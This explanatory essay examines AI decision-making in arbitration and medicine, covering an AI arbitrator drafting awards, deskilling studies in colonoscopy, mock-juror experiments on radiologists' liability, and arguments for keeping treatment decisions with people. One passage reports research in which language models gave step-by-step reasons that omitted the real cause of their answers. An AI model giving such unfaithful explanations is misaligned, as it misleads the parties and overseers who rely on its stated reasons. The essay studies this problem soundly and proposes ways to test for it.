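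Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman make a broader form of this argument in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). They distinguish equitable justice, in which a judge reflects on principles in each case, from codified justice, which applies standard procedures uniformly. They expect AI to push courts towards codified justice. Uniformity has benefits, since two roofers with the same contract and the same message should get the same result. But standards often change because one judge decides a case differently and gives a reason that others find convincing.

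The association can reply that its system can change. It says it continually evaluates the AI Arbitrator's performance, and it can retrain the model or revise the prompts. A human arbitrator can also rewrite any draft. Human judges may be slow to change too.

Retraining works less well if the new awards began as the model's drafts. Suppose 40% of arbitrators, deciding without a draft, would now accept a text message, while the model always drafts an award rejecting it. If the arbitrators who disagree with a draft correct it only half the time, 20% of the new awards will accept text messages. A model retrained on those awards would reflect only half the change in arbitrators' views. The association could avoid this by having arbitrators decide some cases without a draft and giving those awards more weight in training.

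New court rulings could reach the system faster, because a party can cite them and the model can apply them without retraining. But under the rules, the AI and the human arbitrator consider only the positions, arguments and evidence that the parties submit, and a roofer without a lawyer may not know about a recent ruling on text messages. Smaller companies and people representing themselves account for nearly 40% of the American Arbitration Association's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*.

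### Whether the reasons decided the case

Suppose a roofer loses, and the reason given in the award is that the site manager's message was vague. The roofer can check whether this is true, complain that the arbitrator misread the message, and write clearer messages next time. These steps are pointless if the message didn't affect the result, so written reasons are useful only if they are the actual grounds for the decision.

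Reasons also constrain whoever gives them. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. An arbitrator who rejects one message for failing to mention a price has some obligation to reject other messages that don't mention one. If the arbitrator can't accept that consequence, they have cause to reconsider the decision. An explanation written after the decision doesn't constrain it in this way.

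Language models can write explanations that leave out the real reason for their answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models were then more likely to choose the first option on new questions, and they justified it step by step without mentioning the pattern. These were early models, but a model that writes better can also produce a more convincing explanation of a decision it made on other grounds.

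The AI Arbitrator analyses the issues before it drafts the award, so it does not simply add its reasons afterwards. But this order does not prove that the analysis determined the result, because the explanation also came before the answer in the examples from the 2023 experiment.

The reasons people give can be just as misleading. The judges who decided the war-crimes appeal may have responded to the general's remorse, yet their opinions discussed law and policy. A model is easier to check in one respect, because it can decide a case again without a piece of evidence, while a human arbitrator can't forget what they have read. The association could rerun the roofer's case with the text message removed. If the first draft cited the message as the reason for awarding the $18,000 and the new draft still awarded it, the message wasn't the real reason.

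When a human arbitrator signs the draft, its reasons become the arbitrator's own only if they persuaded the arbitrator. The parties have little way of finding out whether they did, because they see neither the analysis nor the draft, and by accepting the rules they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in any related lawsuit.

### Who may judge

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. This argument for human judges would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes. A juror who convicts a defendant of theft could one day stand trial for theft under the same law. This possibility gives the juror a reason to feel the seriousness of the verdict, and makes the trial a way for citizens to govern one another as equals.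 Because a model cannot go to prison or lose its business, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that courts will be ready for robot judges when they also have robot defendants.

A tenant facing eviction might find this unconvincing, since a wealthy judge is unlikely ever to be in the tenant's place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument requires only that the roles could be reversed, but such a remote possibility may do little to make the judge more careful. Accuracy also matters to the person on trial. If juries convicted 4 of every 100 innocent defendants and a model convicted only 2, an innocent defendant would have a strong reason to choose the model.

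The argument is strongest for criminal trials, its main example, where the state punishes someone who never agreed to be there. It is weaker for a dispute between two firms over a bill, though an arbitrator who spent years in construction may once have been in the roofer's position. The American Arbitration Association's June 2026 article *The AI Arbitrator* makes a related concession that AI lacks "lived legal judgment". The human arbitrator who signs the award supplies that judgment only by thinking the case through.

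### Consent, cost and access

Supporters can answer many of these objections by noting that the AI Arbitrator is voluntary. If the builder declines, the association returns the roofer's fee and any existing agreement to arbitrate with the AAA continues under its traditional rules. The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat argues for consent using the example of a traffic ticket, for which Lat would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" because the stakes were low and human judges have biases too.

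For small claims, the alternative to an AI arbitrator may be no decision at all. Suppose the roofer has a 60% chance of recovering the $18,000, which makes the claim worth $10,800 on average. If traditional arbitration would cost the roofer $15,000 in fees and lawyers' time, and each side pays its own costs, the roofer should drop the claim. If the AI process cut that cost by 40%, to $9,000, the claim would be worth pursuing. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) defends automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap.

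A party may consent to an AI arbitrator without a free or informed choice. A roofer who depends on the builder for next year's work may not feel free to refuse. In *The AI Arbitrator*, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects parties to start negotiating over AI-assisted procedures in their contracts. Someone who signs such a clause before any dispute arises knows little about what is at stake. The parties to the 1,500 earlier disputes also had no say in the new ones. One of the New York practitioners asked whether using private awards respected the confidentiality promised to those parties. The association says its training protects confidentiality.

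Low cost also matters less if the losing party was entitled to win. A wrong award costs the roofer $18,000, and he has no ordinary appeal on the merits. The case for the system is therefore strongest where the sums are small, both sides understand the process, and the human arbitrator has time to read the documents as well as the draft.

### Rules on AI decisions

Public courts can't rely on consent in the same way, because a defendant has to appear. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act treats similar uses in arbitration as potentially high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Its preamble states that AI may support judges but that a human must still make the final decision.

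China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in 2022. It encouraged courts to use AI for tasks such as finding similar cases and helping to draft documents, but ruled out letting AI decide in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Responsibility stays with the judge, and users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

Both sets of rules allow a judge to work from a machine's suggestions, so a lot depends on how closely the judge examines them. A Canadian court has set aside an arbitral award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors, such as invented cases. A record of the AI's draft and every change the arbitrator made would help, but if the arbitrator changed nothing, the record wouldn't show whether they had checked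 the draft thoroughly and agreed with it or had barely read it.

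## Doctors who work beside the model: skill, responsibility and liability

An arbitrator who signs one AI draft after another may become worse at deciding cases alone, but nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. Some medical skills are easier to measure. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems now help doctors find adenomas by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

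A doctor's unaided skill matters even when the system is on. Suppose the system marks 90 of every 100 adenomas. A doctor who notices half of the other ten raises the total to 95, while one who checks only what the system marks leaves it at 90. If a developer later asked both doctors to label images for a new model, the second doctor's labels would be worse.

### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them all, and each had already done more than 2,000.

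| Procedures | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the marks become less focused without them. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

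The AI may not have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, going from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried because of the extra work, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be expected if some of them had just had an unusually good three months. The study also had no comparison centres without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway.

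The last row of the table has two possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues point out that AI appears to help if we compare only the second and third rows, although both rates are below the original 28.4%. They suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefits in the same way, if doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But detection with AI was also below the original rate, which could mean that heavier workloads or different patients reduced detection in every procedure. After adjustment, the difference between detection with AI and the original rate was small enough to be due to chance.

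Even a real loss of skill might be acceptable. In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise spotting growths less because they pay more attention to other tasks, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the system is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to raise a hypothesis, and called for better trials.

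### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

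Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may be temporary. When the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. But a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in unaided detection over three years among doctors who were still using AI. It analysed 4,712 patients at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. However, ordinary practice over such a long period could have made up for some loss of skill.

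A letter about the Japanese study suggests that AI may cause a different harm by distracting doctors with trivial growths. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. However, invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so such a large gap may also mean that the two groups of patients differed in some way the researchers had not measured.

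The evidence for lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of it in only one medical study, the Polish one. The evidence for AI's benefits is also incomplete. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients and found that the system used in Poland raised the adenoma detection rate by 26% compared with unaided procedures. But according to another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

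### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

Experienced doctors had decades of practice before AI arrived, but trainees may never get that practice. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025) quotes Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, calling this danger "never-skilling".

The Norwegian study included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The increase with AI was clear, but the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. Using AI therefore didn't measurably change how often the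 doctors found polyps without it.

This result is only partly reassuring. The last phase came about 17 months after the first, and doctors at this stage might normally improve over that time, so AI could have prevented some learning even though their performance did not change. Three of the seven did worse at the end than at the start, but two of these did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, too few to judge. All seven had also learned the basics without AI, so the study cannot show what would happen to someone who had never worked without it.

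In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when the AI was on. They recommend that trainees regularly work with it off.

Trainees who use chatbots are aware of a similar risk. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, nearly all of whom used AI at least several times a week. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Three admitted that an answer had nearly influenced them too much. Several said they relied on their own medical knowledge to notice wrong answers. Trainees who consult a chatbot before thinking a case through may acquire that knowledge more slowly.

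### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

A doctor who has kept enough skill to notice the model's mistakes must also be willing to overrule it, and the law may discourage this. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Axios, 23 November 2026) covers this problem. Its main evidence is an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that NEJM AI published in June 2025.

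Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, which Axios later described as lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had detected the problem, and whether jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes. The table gives results for the brain bleed case.

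| What jurors read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often it misses one | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist missed the bleed or tumour in every version. In the bleed case, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was 23 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when it had also missed it. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

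Jurors can reasonably give some weight to the AI's finding, because it suggests that the bleed was visible on the scan. But they also need to know how often the AI raises false alarms. Suppose 2 of every 100 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags both, along with 8 healthy ones. A radiologist who examines the ten flagged scans carefully should overrule the AI on eight. Only the mistakes reach a court, so a juror never sees the scans on which the radiologist was right to disagree. In the experiment, giving jurors the AI's error rate also made them less likely to blame a radiologist who had overruled it.

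These were simulations, and real jurors would hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case. Few actual cases have tested how AI affects malpractice law. If real jurors judge the same way, radiologists could protect themselves by ordering another scan whenever the AI disagrees with them, even when they are confident the AI is wrong. Bernstein told Axios that this kind of "defensive medicine" could raise costs and make patients anxious.

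Radiologists may reduce their risk of liability by reading a scan first without AI and then again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, found that 52.9% sided with the patient when the radiologist had done this, compared with 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible. Reading the scan unaided first would also keep the radiologist in practice, but it takes time that a busy department may not have.

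### When the unusual treatment is the better one

A missed bleed is plainly an error, but a doctor may have good reason to choose a different treatment from the one the model recommends.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such a choice. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The study included German physicians as well as the public because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

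| Dose given | AI's advice | US public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians were more forgiving overall, but they rated the unusual dose 0.76 points lower when the AI had advised against it. The German public rated the unusual dose about the same with or without the AI's support. Every average was above the middle of the scale, so these differences do not mean that most participants would have condemned the lowest-rated doctor.

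Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong legal incentive to follow an AI that recommends standard care. This may be harmless when the standard treatment suits the patient. But suppose a patient nearly gave up treatment after reacting badly to her last course of chemotherapy. She lives alone, and her doctor believes she will stop coming if the next course is as hard. The model recommends the standard dose. The doctor thinks a lower dose, which the patient would probably complete, would reduce her risk of serious deterioration from 30% to 24%.

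Suppose also that a patient who deteriorated would always sue, and that she would win half the time if the doctor had followed the model and three-quarters of the time if the doctor had overruled it. These figures are close to the mock jurors' verdicts on the brain bleed. The doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit is then

- 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%, with the standard dose
- 0.24 × 0.75, or 18%, with the lower dose.

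The lower dose is better for the patient but worse for the doctor. It would be legally safer only if it brought her risk below 20%. Real patients sue much less often, but the comparison holds if they are equally likely to sue after either choice.

Legal pressure can also spread blame unevenly. The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues in *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026) that doctors who disagree with the AI may have to justify their decision in a way that doctors who agree with it do not. If the patient comes to harm, a doctor who followed the AI shares responsibility with the hospital and the manufacturer, while a doctor who rejected its advice may look reckless. Judges, by contrast, normally have to give reasons whichever side wins.

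If doctors follow the model because they fear lawsuits, their decisions will also be poor data for retraining it. Awards that began as the AI Arbitrator's own drafts would have the same problem.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that the American Medical Association has called for federal and state laws protecting physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and publish data on how their products perform. A law that protected only doctors who followed the AI would make overruling it look even riskier. To remove the pressure to follow the AI, the law would also have to protect doctors who overruled it for a good reason.

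### Two arguments for leaving treatment to people

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give machines certain decisions even if machines could make them. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and he was disturbed when some psychiatrists took it as a step towards automated therapy. The book also answers John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in law or psychiatry, but thought it would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

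Weizenbaum argued that people understand one another partly because they have bodies, families and fears of their own. A machine without these could process facts about a patient's suffering but would lack the understanding that entitles a person to judge what to do about it. More accurate models do not refute this argument, because it does not depend on accuracy. But it gives little help in deciding which tasks require such understanding. Marking an adenoma on a screen surely doesn't, while deciding whether to continue treating a dying patient may. The argument also assumes that patients should share Weizenbaum's objection, but a patient could reasonably care more about getting the right treatment than about whether the person or machine that chose it understands suffering.

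Parsons and Rodman make a more practical argument in a 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and often has no single correct answer. Patients may have several illnesses, or goals that differ from those measured in clinical trials, so departing from the technically correct answer can be good medicine, but "someone must answer for that deviation".

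In Parsons and Rodman's view, the doctor's lasting role is to accept the risk of acting under uncertainty and answer for the result. Someone who knows they will bear that responsibility weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A doctor who expects to see the patient again will also consider how to preserve their relationship if the treatment fails. Parsons and Rodman add that this responsibility is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. A doctor who approves every recommendation without thinking may be legally responsible but doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one who has lost the skill needed to question the model.

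### What patients would pay for human ownership

Suppose doctors' treatment choices lead to avoidable harm for 6 of every 100 patients, and a model's choices would do so for 4. Leaving the decision to doctors then harms two more patients in every 100. Those two can demand an explanation from their doctor, and perhaps compensation, but they would probably prefer to have avoided the harm. A hospital or the model's manufacturer could pay compensation even if the model made the decision.

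Some evidence supports this reply. Formulas have often predicted better than clinicians, and recent models have scored higher than physicians on tests of written answers. Štajduhar (2026), in *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, asks whether we should adopt a model that makes fewer errors than people, and notes that human judgement is a fallible standard.

Parsons and Rodman could answer that "better" is hard to define when treatment has no single correct answer. If the model's advantage is measured by deaths, it means less to a patient who would accept a shorter life to spend more of it at home. But the patient could tell the model about that preference too, and a doctor may ignore it. The woman with ovarian cancer could tell a chatbot that she nearly gave up treatment, and it might then recommend the lower dose. The doctor's advantage would be in noticing what she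 had not said, such as fear that showed in her face.

Having a stake in the outcome may make doctors more careful, but it doesn't always improve their decisions. The malpractice studies suggest that it can also push them towards an unnecessary scan or a dose that doesn't suit the patient. The stake Parsons and Rodman have in mind includes the doctor's relationship with the patient, which may encourage better choices than fear of a lawsuit does. How well their argument works in practice therefore depends partly on how the law treats doctors who disagree with a model for good reasons.

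The case for letting the model decide is strongest where nearly everyone wants the same result and researchers can measure it, as with finding a brain bleed. For treatment choices, researchers running a fair trial would first ask patients which results mattered to them. They could then randomly assign some patients to a doctor who could overrule the model and others to the model's recommendation, and compare the groups by the patients' own priorities. If the patients whose doctors could overrule the model did worse, a hospital that still let doctors make the final decision should tell its patients how much worse.
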